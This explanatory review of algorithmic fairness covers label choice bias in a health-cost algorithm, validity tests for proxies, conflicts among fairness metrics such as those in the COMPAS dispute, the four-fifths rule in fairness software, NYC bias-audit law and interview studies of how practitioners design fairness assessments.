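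This figure, the study's best known, measures how far the algorithm was from treating equally sick Black and White patients alike, under one way of closing the gap. It doesn't predict what a better algorithm would achieve, because the simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which no algorithm could know in advance. The simulation also gave the places of healthier White patients to sicker Black patients but never to sicker White ones.

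Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random at the same rates for each level of risk score, and 26.9% if it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each level.

### Changing what the algorithm predicts

Obermeyer and colleagues then used the hospital's data to train three new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the 3% of patients that each model rated as highest risk.

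| What the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Share of selected patients who are Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it was trained for, but none did badly on the others. The racial mix varied far more than performance did, with the Black share almost twice as high under the third model as under the first. A developer who looked only at predictive performance could have justified choosing any of the three, and might not have noticed how much the choice affected the racial mix.

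Cost was also a reasonable choice. The programs are meant partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this type by how accurately they predicted costs. Counting chronic conditions has weaknesses too, because patients who see doctors less often may have undiagnosed illnesses. If so, the true gap in health was probably even larger than the study found.

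Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on national data for about 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Together, the researchers and the manufacturer tried replacing future cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758. This was an experiment, and the paper reports only a hope of including such improvements in a future version. It also doesn't show whether patients chosen this way would benefit more from the program.

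Obermeyer and colleagues later called this kind of problem "label choice bias" in a guide, the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*. Manski (2021), in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, notes that the guide does not recommend removing race from clinical risk assessments. Removing race would have made no difference here because the algorithm never used it.

Singh and Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, found that models trained to predict high spending in a nationally representative US survey also inherited racial bias. They used standard bias mitigation methods to narrow the health gap between the Black and white people the models placed in the top tenth.

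Later researchers have mostly used a synthetic dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues released to protect patients' privacy. It imitates the statistical patterns in the real records, so results from it are less certain than results from the records themselves. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used it to study what a developer should do when cost is the only target available. They trained one model to predict future costs from 150 pieces of information, including past costs and demographic details, and another to predict them from 128 measures of current health, without those details or past costs. The smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the following year, and selected more Black patients, regardless of how many places the program had. Past costs help a model predict future costs, but they also help it identify people who get less care than they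 need and predict lower costs for them.

The most recent reanalysis, *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), converted the algorithm's scores into predicted numbers of chronic conditions. The predictions averaged 1.35 conditions, very close to the actual average of 1.36. But they were too low by 0.78 conditions for the sickest third of the records, and too high for the rest. About 49% of Black patients' records fell into that sickest third, compared with 33% of White patients' records. Black patients were therefore disadvantaged partly because the score underestimated illness in very sick people of both races. Even among these very sick patients, a gap between Black and White patients remained. A model trained directly on chronic conditions showed no detectable error in any of the groups of similar patients examined.

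### What a practitioner could check beforehand

Jacobs and Wallach recommend testing a measurement for reliability (whether it is consistent) and for seven kinds of construct validity before using it. The last column of the table applies each test to a school that uses failing grades as a proxy for needing tutoring.

| Test | Question | What the school could check |
|---|---|---|
| Test–retest reliability | Does the result stay the same if the construct hasn't changed? | Whether a student who fails one month would pass the next with work of the same standard |
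| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Whether teachers see obvious mistakes in the list of failing students |
| Content validity | Does the measurement cover everything relevant to the construct, and nothing else? | What need includes besides low grades, and what else affects grades |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with trusted measures of the same construct? | Whether experienced tutors who assess a sample of students pick out the same ones |
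| Discriminant validity | Is it picking up some other construct? | Whether grades depend on the campus or on behaviour more than need could explain |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related things that weren't used to make it? | Whether failing students in every group struggle in the next course |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support hypotheses that people have good reason to hold about the construct? | Whether students who missed months of school appear to need more help |
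| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on it? | Whether teachers start changing grades to get places for their students |

People may disagree about what need means, so content validity requires the school to say which idea of need it is using. The school then has to choose the right factors and combine them in the right way. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is always a matter of degree, so none of these tests gives a simple pass or fail.

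Some bad measurements fail several tests at once. Many US school districts rate teachers with "value-added" models, which use changes in students' test scores as a proxy for how effective a teacher is. One New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, so the score was neither reliable nor plausible. Another teacher got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and students' parents, which suggests poor convergent validity. The scores also had serious consequences, because districts used them in decisions about who kept their jobs, which encouraged teachers to teach to the test.

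Other bad measurements pass some of the tests. If two tools both use arrests as a proxy for crime, their scores will probably agree, but that only shows that they share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach therefore warn against checking a new measurement against one that nobody has properly validated.

It is less clear whether these tests would have caught the problem with health costs. According to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026), cost would have passed a conventional validity assessment as a reliable measure of how much care people use. Jacobs and Wallach think cost lacks content validity because it reflects access to care as well as health, and lacks predictive validity because Black and White patients with similar predicted costs were not equally healthy. They also treat the low share of Black patients selected, about 18%, as a warning about discriminant validity.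 The 18% figure is weaker evidence than they suggest, since Black patients made up only 12% of the sample.

The disagreement is largely about how assessors carry out the tests. Costs and health needs are highly correlated overall, so an assessor who looked at all patients together could easily have approved the proxy. Comparing the health of Black and White patients with the same score would have revealed the gap. Jacobs and Wallach made their case after Obermeyer and colleagues published these results, so it doesn't show that a practitioner using their list would have thought to make that comparison.

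Lack of data was probably not the main obstacle. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national dataset, so it could presumably have found the problem earlier. An organisation with less data may still be able to compare possible targets on a small sample. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method called AEquity and reports that 1,024 patient records, 3% of those available, were enough to identify the least biased of the same three outcomes: total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. The method still works only if someone has already recorded a better outcome.

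### When there is no better outcome to use

Health systems can count diagnoses, but courts have no record of who really commits crimes. Researchers can sometimes get evidence from outside the system, but only for a few crimes. One study that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite used mobile phone movements to estimate how much people were speeding, and found that the number of speeding tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after accounting for this.

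Without that evidence, even a basic decision about the model can depend on guesswork. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues consider whether a tool that predicts arrests should use a person's neighbourhood. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a more heavily policed area. If neighbourhood has little effect on how people behave, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because heavier policing makes each crime more likely to lead to an arrest. They are therefore less likely to offend again but may be more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to the model would then improve its predictions of arrests but worsen its predictions of crime.

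The researchers tested this with records of 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large US county. They had real data on arrests but had to simulate the offending, so they tried a range of assumptions about how it varied by neighbourhood. Leaving neighbourhood out of the model gave better results if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age with the same record, and worse results if they were sufficiently more likely to. The developer cannot tell from the arrest records which assumption is true, so has to rely on what criminologists know about policing and crime.

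## Why do different fairness metrics give different verdicts?

Even if a school had a perfect record of which students need tutoring, and so avoided the problems with proxies, it would still have to choose a fairness metric.

Most metrics start from four counts. A student the model selects is a true positive if she needs tutoring and a false positive if she doesn't. A student it passes over is a false negative if he needs tutoring and a true negative if he doesn't. The true positive rate is the share of students who need tutoring whom the model selects, and the false positive rate is the share of students who don't need tutoring whom it selects. Precision is the share of selected students who need tutoring.

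| Metric | What has to match | The question in plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate parity (demographic parity) | The share of each group that the model selects | Do both groups get places at the same rate? |
| Equalized odds | The true positive rate and the false positive rate | Do students with the same need have the same chance of a place, whatever their group? |
| Equal precision (predictive parity) | The share of selected people who have the outcome | Is a place equally likely to go to a student in need in either group? |
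| Calibration | The share of people with the outcome at each score | Does a score of 7 mean the same thing in both groups? |
| Individual fairness | Decisions about similar people | Do two students with similar needs get similar treatment? |
| Counterfactual fairness | The real decision and the one in an imagined world | Would this student have got the same answer if she had belonged to the other group? |

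Calibration and equal precision sound similar, but a calibrated score can still have unequal precision across groups above a cutoff, as *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) points out. Suppose that, in both groups, 60% of people who score 6 and 90% of people who score 9 have the outcome. If a school selects everyone who scores above 5, precision will be close to 90% in a group where most of those selected score 9, and close to 60% in a group where most score 6.

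Individual and counterfactual fairness concern single people instead of group averages, and the four counts are not enough to check either. To check individual fairness, someone has to decide which students count as similar. Counterfactual fairness requires working out what else would have been different if a student had belonged to another group. Changing only the student's group in the data and rerunning the model is not enough, because the student might also have gone to a different campus and had different teachers. The practitioner therefore needs a causal model, which is a set of assumptions about what affects what.

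### The same numbers as tutoring and as fraud investigation

The metrics based on counts can disagree even in a very simple case. Here a model selects people from two groups of 100.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 50 | 20 |
| People the model selects | 50 | 20 |
| Selected people who have the outcome | 40 | 16 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 80% (40 of 50) | 80% (16 of 20) |
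| Precision | 80% (40 of 50) | 80% (16 of 20) |
| False positive rate | 20% (10 of 50) | 5% (4 of 80) |

If the outcome is needing tutoring, the school can defend these decisions to parents in either group. A student who needs tutoring has an 80% chance of getting a place, whichever group they are in. Group A gets two and a half times as many places because it has two and a half times as many students who need them. The false positive rates differ, but a false positive here only means that a student gets tutoring they don't need.

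Requiring equal selection rates could make things worse. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, repeat a warning from Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan that an organisation can equalise selection rates by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other. If the school picked 50 students from group B at random, the selection rates would match, but the school would reach only about 10 of the group's 20 students in need, down from 16, while giving out 30 more places.

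Now suppose the people in the table are claiming benefits, the outcome is fraud, and the model selects people to investigate. The numbers in the table stay the same, but the false positives are now honest people under investigation. The agency investigates one in five honest claimants in group A and one in twenty in group B. If an investigation stops someone's payments for ten weeks, honest claimants in group A lose two weeks' payments on average, and those in group B lose half a week's. Honest claimants in group A have good reason to call this unfair, even though the agency can truthfully reply that 80% of the people it investigates in each group committed fraud.

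The effect of a false negative also depends on what the model is used for. A student whom the model misses loses a benefit, while a fraudster whom it misses avoids a penalty. The same contrast exists in criminal justice. Chouldechova analyzes cases where a high risk score brings a harsher penalty, but she notes that US federal courts also have a tool, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, meant to support efforts to reduce risk. A high score on that tool may bring a benefit.

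### Why the gap cannot simply be closed

The agency cannot equalise the false positive rates without changing something else, as a short derivation shows.

Take a group of N people with a base rate of p, so that pN people have the outcome. The model finds a share of them equal to the true positive rate (TPR), which gives TPR × pN true positives. Precision, also called positive predictive value (PPV), then fixes how many false positives come with them. At 80% precision there is one false positive for every four true positives, and in general there are (1 − PPV)/PPV for each one. Dividing the false positives by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate (FPR):

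FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For group A, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. For group B, it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. If precision and the true positive rate are the same in both groups but the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too. Group A has more fraudsters, so an equally precise search wrongly flags more honest people there, and they make up a larger share of the group's honest people because it has fewer of them.

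The agency can therefore equalise the false positive rates only by giving up something else. It could investigate 12 more honest people in group B, which would raise the false positive rate there to 20% but lower precision to 50%. Or it could lower group A's rate to 5% by investigating only two or three honest people there. If precision stayed at 80%, it would then catch about 10 of the group's 50 fraudsters instead of 40. Being stricter about whom it investigates in group A would probably raise precision and let it catch more than 10, but precision would then differ between the groups.

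The conflict disappears if the groups have equal base rates or if the model never selects anyone wrongly. Chouldechova cites concurrent work by Kleinberg and colleagues that found a similar conflict between calibration and giving both groups the same average score among people with the same outcome.

### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict became a public argument in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of a new arrest. Everyone involved was asking whether the scores were fair to Black and white defendants, but they measured fairness with different calculations.

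Journalists at ProPublica used records from Broward County, Florida, to group defendants by whether they had reoffended, then compared their COMPAS risk ratings. Among those who had not reoffended, the share rated high risk was nearly twice as large for Black defendants as for white defendants. Among those who had, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as low risk about half as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, instead looked at the defendants rated high risk and found that similar shares of Black and white defendants went on to reoffend. COMPAS also passed a third team's calibration test.

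Chouldechova reanalysed the records of 6,150 defendants and found support for both calculations. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. According to the equation, even with equal precision and equal true positive rates, these figures would make Black defendants who did not reoffend about 1.6 times as likely to be rated high-risk as white defendants who did not reoffend. Some critics thought ProPublica had set the cutoff for "high risk" too low, at scores above 4, but a large imbalance remained when Chouldechova raised it to 7.

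The two calculations matter to different people. A judge doesn't know whether a defendant will reoffend, and needs a given score to indicate the same risk for everyone. Defendants who won't reoffend care about their chance of being wrongly rated high risk, which nobody can calculate until years later. Both calculations also count a new arrest as reoffending, so some of the difference between 51% and 39% may come from differences in policing.

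Chouldechova's result is about exact equality, which few practitioners would insist on. The equation can also be used to calculate the effect of allowing small gaps. With the COMPAS base rates, a tool with 70% precision and a 60% true positive rate in both groups would have a false positive rate of 27% in the group with the higher base rate and 16% in the other. If precision were 75% in the first group, its false positive rate would fall to 21%. A practitioner who accepts gaps of up to five percentage points could then pass the tool on all three metrics.

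The same slack narrows the gap in false positive rates less when base rates are further apart. In the fraud example, raising group A's precision to 85% would cut its false positive rate from 20% to 14%, still far above group B's 5%. A much better model, with precision and true positive rates of 95% in both groups, would lower the false positive rates to about 5% and 1.25%. Honest people in group A would still face four times the risk of an investigation, so whether the metrics appear to conflict may depend on whether the rates are compared by ratio or by difference. The equation shows that such numbers are possible, but the available data may not be enough to build a model that achieves them.

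### Are these disputes about what fairness means?

Jacobs and Wallach, whose tests of validity apply to constructs such as need, argue that fairness is a construct too. They call it "essentially contested", meaning that people hold several ideas of fairness, some of which conflict. People who share an idea of fairness may still disagree about how to measure it, and evidence can help resolve that disagreement, but people who hold different ideas are disagreeing about values. Jacobs and Wallach think that most well-known arguments over metrics are about values, and that putting them in mathematical terms hides the choice from the people the systems affect.

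COMPAS is one of Jacobs and Wallach's main examples. Another is the argument between supporters of group fairness and individual fairness, which they see as a disagreement about how much one person's experience should count when the group averages match. Even supporters of individual fairness may disagree about what makes two people similar. One proposed method assumes that a computer can know each applicant's "true quality", which, as Jacobs and Wallach point out, people also dispute. They also think a metric that compares groups could capture at most one or two of four ideas of equal opportunity that the philosopher Richard Arneson discusses.

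The COMPAS dispute fits their argument well. Both sets of figures were correct, and more records of the same kind could not have shown which set to use.

The tutoring and fraud example fits less well. Someone might hold a single idea of fairness, for instance that nobody should suffer for something they didn't do, and still care about false positives in one case and hardly in the other. The difference is how a mistake affects the person, which is partly a question of fact. The COMPAS case also involves a factual question, because the metrics conflict only if the base rates really differ. If policing explained most of the recorded difference, better measurement would remove much of the conflict. Jacobs and Wallach make a good case that such disputes can be about values, but they reason from a few prominent academic debates and don't show how often this is true.

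### When equal performance misleads

People who agree about values can also misread a gap in a model's performance between groups. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model will generally perform differently across groups if the groups differ. Yet practitioners who run disaggregated evaluations usually treat unequal performance as a sign that something is wrong with the model.

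Suppose a clinic uses a blood test to predict which patients in two groups will develop an illness. In both groups, 10% of patients with a low reading become ill, and 60% of those with a high reading do. The most accurate rule predicts illness only for high readings. It is right for 90% of patients with low readings and 60% of those with high ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a low reading | 80% | 20% |
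| Patients with a high reading | 20% | 80% |
| Accuracy of the best rule | 84% | 66% |

No rule based on this test could do better for group B, so the 18-point gap is not a fault in the model. Without a better test, the clinic could close the gap only by making more mistakes in group A.

Pfohl and colleagues recommend an extra comparison that takes such differences into account. The clinic would give more weight to patients with high readings until the whole population had the same mix of readings as group B, and then compare accuracy in the two. Here, accuracy would be 66% in both, so the mix of readings explains the gap. If a gap remained, the same reading might mean different things in different groups, perhaps because the clinic hadn't recorded something that affects health. Adding each patient's group to the model's inputs might then improve its predictions.

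The right adjustment depends on what causes what. Pfohl and colleagues analysed six ways in which groups could differ, and in only one were the best possible predictions guaranteed to have equal true and false positive rates across groups. In that case, the outcome causes the signs that the model uses as inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, and the groups differ only in how common the outcome is. Even then, the guarantee holds only if the model does not use group membership.

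They also tried their method on US census data, comparing racial and ethnic groups. One model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and another predicted whether they had public health insurance. Differences in people's recorded characteristics explained more of the performance gaps for income than for insurance. For insurance, adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group.

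Equal performance can be misleading too. If a clinic tests only patients who look ill, as in the celiac disease project, equal accuracy among them is little evidence of equal accuracy among everyone else. A poor model could also pass the weighted comparison if it made the same mistakes about everyone with a given reading, because the comparison can't distinguish a poor model from cases that are hard to predict. These comparisons also assume that accurate predictions of the recorded outcome serve fairness, which was not true when that outcome was health costs.

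### How a rule of thumb became a threshold in software

A practitioner who has chosen a metric still needs to know how large a gap is acceptable. Software often supplies a threshold, usually based on the 20% gap allowed by the four-fifths rule in US hiring guidelines. Under that rule, a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's.

*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) traces the rule to guidance that California issued in 1972. According to one account, the 80% threshold was a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%. Enforcement staff could not be expected to run statistical tests, so the rule gave them a quick way to decide which employers to examine more closely. Federal agencies adopted it in 1978 and explained that it was "not intended as a legal definition".

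The law requires much more. In the United States, "disparate impact" is the legal term for harm to a protected group from a policy that looks neutral. Someone who brings a case has to choose a suitable population for comparison, find a statistically significant difference and link it to a particular practice. The employer can then argue that the business needs the practice. Courts give more weight to significance tests than to the four-fifths rule, and the federal rules on fair lending don't mention that rule in connection with disparate impact.

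Computer scientists nevertheless turned the ratio into a fairness metric and named it "disparate impact". They also changed it to compare each group with the majority instead of the group with the highest rate. Watkins and Chen looked at seven fairness toolkits and commercial products in early 2022 and found that all but Microsoft's Fairlearn suggested an 80% threshold. The instructions for one, Audit-AI, described the ratio as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC", the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Another, Aequitas, applied the threshold to other metrics, including false positive rates, and told users that their model would "pass". Watkins and Chen mention a data scientist who couldn't find a threshold in Fairlearn, looked in IBM's AI Fairness 360 and used 80%.

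The ratio also depends on which result a practitioner counts. If 2% of one group and 1% of another get a job interview, the ratio is 0.5, well below the threshold. If the practitioner counts rejections instead, the rates are 98% and 99%, and the ratio is 0.99. In hiring, being selected is clearly the good result, but someone who applies the same software to fraud has to notice that it is now the bad one.

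The rule may soon lose its official standing, though withdrawing the guidelines would not remove the threshold from the software. In June 2026 the US Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). The commission has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

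### A ratio fixed by city law

New York City requires a similar ratio to be calculated but sets no threshold for it. Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool to make hiring or promotion decisions unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employers have published information about the results. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

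An independent auditor must divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8. For tools that score applicants, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The law doesn't specify which ratios are acceptable or require the auditor to check whether the tool picks people who can do the job. If the two groups in the earlier table were job applicants, the audit would report a ratio of 0.4 for group B and could leave out that both groups have the same precision and true positive rate.

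*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 of these audits published by November 2024. Just over half contained at least one ratio below 0.8. But 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and a few lacked it for most applicants. Where the audits gave the number of such applicants, Gerchick and colleagues recalculated the ratios. If all these applicants belonged to whichever group they were checking, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the more realistic assumption that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure was 28%.

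Even when the law set the formula, auditors could interpret it differently. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. Employers can also use data pooled from other companies, or test data if they have too little of their own. Some of the test data were scores from a random number generator.

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published their study in June 2025. That December, the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", as the law firm DLA Piper explains in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department had found one problem in 32 companies' audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same set. Three quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached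 the department. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

Employers also largely decide whether the law applies to them. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, it covers a tool only if the tool's output is the sole or most important factor in a decision, or overrides other conclusions. An employer who says a recruiter gives more weight to something else may not need an audit.

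Enforcement may become stricter now that the department has a new commissioner, a larger budget and more staff. In a November alert, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Hiring is only one part of the department's agenda, which also includes personalised pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

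### Which metrics researchers use

Published research uses many more metrics than the New York law, but most studies use closely related ones. *How is fairness measured in practice?*, by Putman, Lewis and Rudoler, reviewed 312 peer-reviewed articles from 2015 to early 2025 about fairness in predictive algorithms. The median article used three metrics, and together the articles used 144 different metrics 989 times. About 80% of those uses were of metrics calculated from the four counts of right and wrong decisions, such as equalized odds. Selection-rate parity was also among the most common choices.

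Few of the articles explained why their metrics suited the case. Three quarters only cited earlier work that had used the same metrics, and about 5% gave evidence that a metric was valid for the situation they used it in. In 81% of the articles, the researchers equated a lack of measured bias with fairness. Two articles involved people who use the algorithm, and none involved the people it makes predictions about.

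These are academic studies, and assessments inside companies may look different. But Putman and colleagues warn that an organisation can try many metrics and report only the flattering ones, which could happen in either setting. The agency in the fraud example could truthfully report that its precision and true positive rates were equal across groups, and leave out how many honest people it had investigated in each group.

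## Where do practitioners get stuck when they design a fairness assessment?

Deng and colleagues' claim that practitioners struggle to formulate fairness questions relies heavily on one study of technology companies, *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019). The researchers believe it was the first systematic investigation of how commercial teams deal with fairness. They interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 teams at 10 companies, whose products included image captioning, chatbots, web search and tutoring software, and then surveyed 267 practitioners to see how common the same difficulties were.

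In most of the interviews, people described times when their team had discovered a fairness problem. The interviewers then asked them to imagine going back with an oracle that could answer any question, so that they would say what they needed even if they thought no tool could provide it. An engineer working on automated essay scoring wanted to know which schools to collect essays from. The model needed examples of high-scoring essays by African American students to score those students fairly, but these were rare in the data, and the team didn't know how to find more without paying people to score every essay.

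Many people declined to be interviewed, often because they feared bad publicity or revealing trade secrets. The researchers had also sought out teams whose products had been in the news for bias. Those who took part were therefore probably more motivated than most to improve fairness, but they still struggled.

### Choosing the groups

A team that wants to compare groups first has to decide which ones. A technical director who worked on general-purpose machine learning tools told Holstein and colleagues that people usually start with ethnicity and gender, but that the right groups depend on the product. For software that assesses writing, whether someone is a native speaker may matter more.

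The researchers asked many of the survey questions only to people for whom they were relevant, so each percentage covers only the people who were asked that question. For example, they asked 80% of respondents about help identifying relevant groups, and 62% of those said it would be very or extremely useful.

A team may also know which group its system serves poorly and still be unable to investigate the problem. Customers complained that one image captioning system recognised celebrities from some countries but misidentified major celebrities from others. A developer explained that adding photos of Taiwanese celebrities was hard because nobody on the team knew what they looked like. Someone labelling photos for a test set would have had the same difficulty.

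Several teams held meetings to imagine everything that could go wrong, and a few quizzed job applicants about fairness in the hope of hiring people who would notice more. Some also ran user studies, but a researcher who worked on chatbots could recruit only eight or ten participants at a time. Teams tended to learn from the public what they had missed. A software engineer said that you find out about fairness problems when "someone raises hell online". In the survey, 51% of respondents rated it at least "very accurate" that their teams often discovered serious problems only after releasing a product.

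A complaint doesn't show how common a problem is. A product manager for a translation system wanted a hundred more examples of any mistake a customer reported, because colleagues would be more willing to fix a pattern than a single case. A lack of complaints doesn't rule out problems either. When asked whether their team had found potential fairness problems, 63% of respondents answered, and about half of them said yes. Among the others who answered, 55% thought undetected problems probably or definitely existed.

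Large products can have too many groups to check. For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 practitioners at seven big technology companies. All 11 built recommender systems, which choose the videos, products or job advertisements each person sees. Two said they had thousands of groups to consider, and one of them added that most of the data was too sparse to compare the groups.

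The number of groups grows quickly when a team combines attributes. Five attributes with four values each produce 1,024 combinations. A test set of 10,000 people spread evenly across them would have about ten people in each, far too few to measure an error rate. The team has to leave out most of these groups, and it can't use a metric to decide which ones.

### Finding a metric that fits the product

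Several teams that Holstein and colleagues interviewed had searched the research literature for fairness metrics, and often found none that suited their product. Equalized odds and equal precision apply when a system makes a decision about a person and someone can later tell whether the decision was right. A photo caption or a page of search results doesn't fit that description. These products also tend to cause representational harm, while most published metrics deal with allocative harm.

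One team's image captioner often labelled female doctors as nurses. The team noticed the problem because it had designed its test set to reveal such problems, and fixed it by replacing both words with "healthcare professional". The captions became less specific, but the team didn't have to decide how many wrong labels would be acceptable.

A team working on image search experimented with ways to change the results for "CEO", which were mostly pictures of white men. In user studies, many people objected to the company "manipulating" the results, which they regarded as an objective picture of society, but the product manager thought there was a strong case for showing a wider variety of people. Before measuring anything, the team would have to decide whether to compare the results with the actual share of women among chief executives or with some other standard.

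Few teams in the survey seem to have had a metric they used regularly. The researchers asked only 26% of respondents about this, and 23% of those (about 16 people) said it was at least "very accurate" that their team had fairness metrics.

Interviews rely on people's memories of such decisions. For *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022) watched teams try to make them. They worked with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. They interviewed a manager from each team, then held two 90-minute workshops with each of seven teams, where a researcher helped the team plan a disaggregated evaluation of its own product. The workshops followed a series of questions adapted from Barocas, Guo and colleagues. The researchers encouraged teams to continue planning during the two to six weeks between workshops, but none of the teams discussed the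 evaluation in that time.

Some teams could use a standard metric, but most had to work out what good performance meant. One team made software that suggests words as people type, and the company judged it by how often users accepted the suggestions. A manager on the team objected that "usage is not a success metric". Two groups might accept suggestions equally often even if the suggestions were worse for one of them. For example, people who find typing difficult might accept a word that isn't quite what they meant. A difference in usage would also be hard to interpret, because one group might like the feature less.

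This team invented new metrics for the quality of the suggestions and the severity of the worst failures. Four of the seven teams had trouble agreeing on whether to evaluate with new metrics or the ones they already used.

The recommender practitioners also made their own metrics. They usually started with some from earlier projects, which one of them called "intuition-based", then wrote more than five new ones for each system. One had found little useful research but said they had not had much time to look. Half struggled to reuse colleagues' metrics because the code didn't come with an explanation of its purpose. They also couldn't fully test a system on past data, because people's behaviour changes in response to what the system recommends. Yan and colleagues conducted these interviews in 2022, so the findings may not reflect what the same companies do now.

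### When practitioners have a different idea of fairness

Everyone in these studies knew that fairness was the subject, at least by the time the questions turned to it, and many had worked on it before. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (December 2025), Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos instead left fairness out of their invitations, to avoid attracting only people already interested in it. They recruited 26 people with practical experience of AI projects. Their participants averaged about four and a half years' experience and had worked on projects in 23 countries.

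Some practitioners were unfamiliar with the idea of fairness, and one said it was the "first time I hear about fairness". When the interviewers asked what fairness meant in AI, 12 participants talked about the quality of the data, such as whether it was balanced and accurate. Ten talked about how the model behaves, including whether sensitive attributes affect its decisions, and four talked about ethical responsibility. Some participants gave more than one of these answers.

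Good data can help make a system fairer, but it doesn't guarantee a fair result. In the tutoring example, complete, balanced records would not have revealed the lenient marking on one campus, and a practitioner who thinks of fairness as balanced data would have no reason to look for it.

A few participants confused fairness with accuracy. One of them, discussing a COVID-19 dataset, said a model was fair if its accuracy was above 80%. By this standard, a model could be wrong about everyone in a small group and still count as fair. Another participant knew how to compare false positive rates between groups, but also named the F1-score as a main fairness metric. The F1-score combines precision and the true positive rate into one measure of performance, and doesn't compare groups unless someone calculates it separately for each.

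When the interviewers asked how teams turn fairness concerns into software requirements, one participant, who worked on smart city applications, described a requirement that the model should "consistently predict the traffic level across all road types". A team could easily test this, but it compares roads instead of people. It would protect people only if the road types matched the groups someone was worried about, and the requirement doesn't specify any groups.

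Participants' answers when interviewers asked them for a definition may not reflect how well they do their jobs. Participants could recognise unfairness without naming a metric. An engineer in Ecuador, for example, explained that a recognition system had performed badly for people with dark skin because the training data came from the United States and didn't match the local population. However, the interviewers gave a definition and an example to anyone who seemed unfamiliar with fairness, so the later answers may make participants look better informed than they were at the start.

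### Getting data about people

Once a team has chosen its groups and a metric, it needs to know who belongs to which group. Companies that make software for American schools usually can't collect students' race or gender because of privacy law and school and district rules. Holstein and colleagues asked 69% of their respondents about tools for assessing fairness without individuals' demographic details, and 70% of those asked said such tools would be at least very useful.

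A few teams tried to use information about whole regions or organisations instead, but all of them soon gave up because they lacked the time and staff. A more basic weakness of the method is that the information may not describe the people who use the product. A practitioner who worked on tutoring software pointed out that a company may know the make-up of a school without knowing that only its gifted students, or only those in remedial classes, use the software.

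Other teams tried to guess people's demographics. A data scientist in automated hiring had helped build a tool that estimated applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names and the locations of their computers, but the team decided not to use it, partly because it was buggy. Interviewees also worried that such tools could be biased. If the tool often misclassified people from one ethnic group, a comparison between groups would mix the tool's errors with the hiring system's, so the team would have to assess the tool first.

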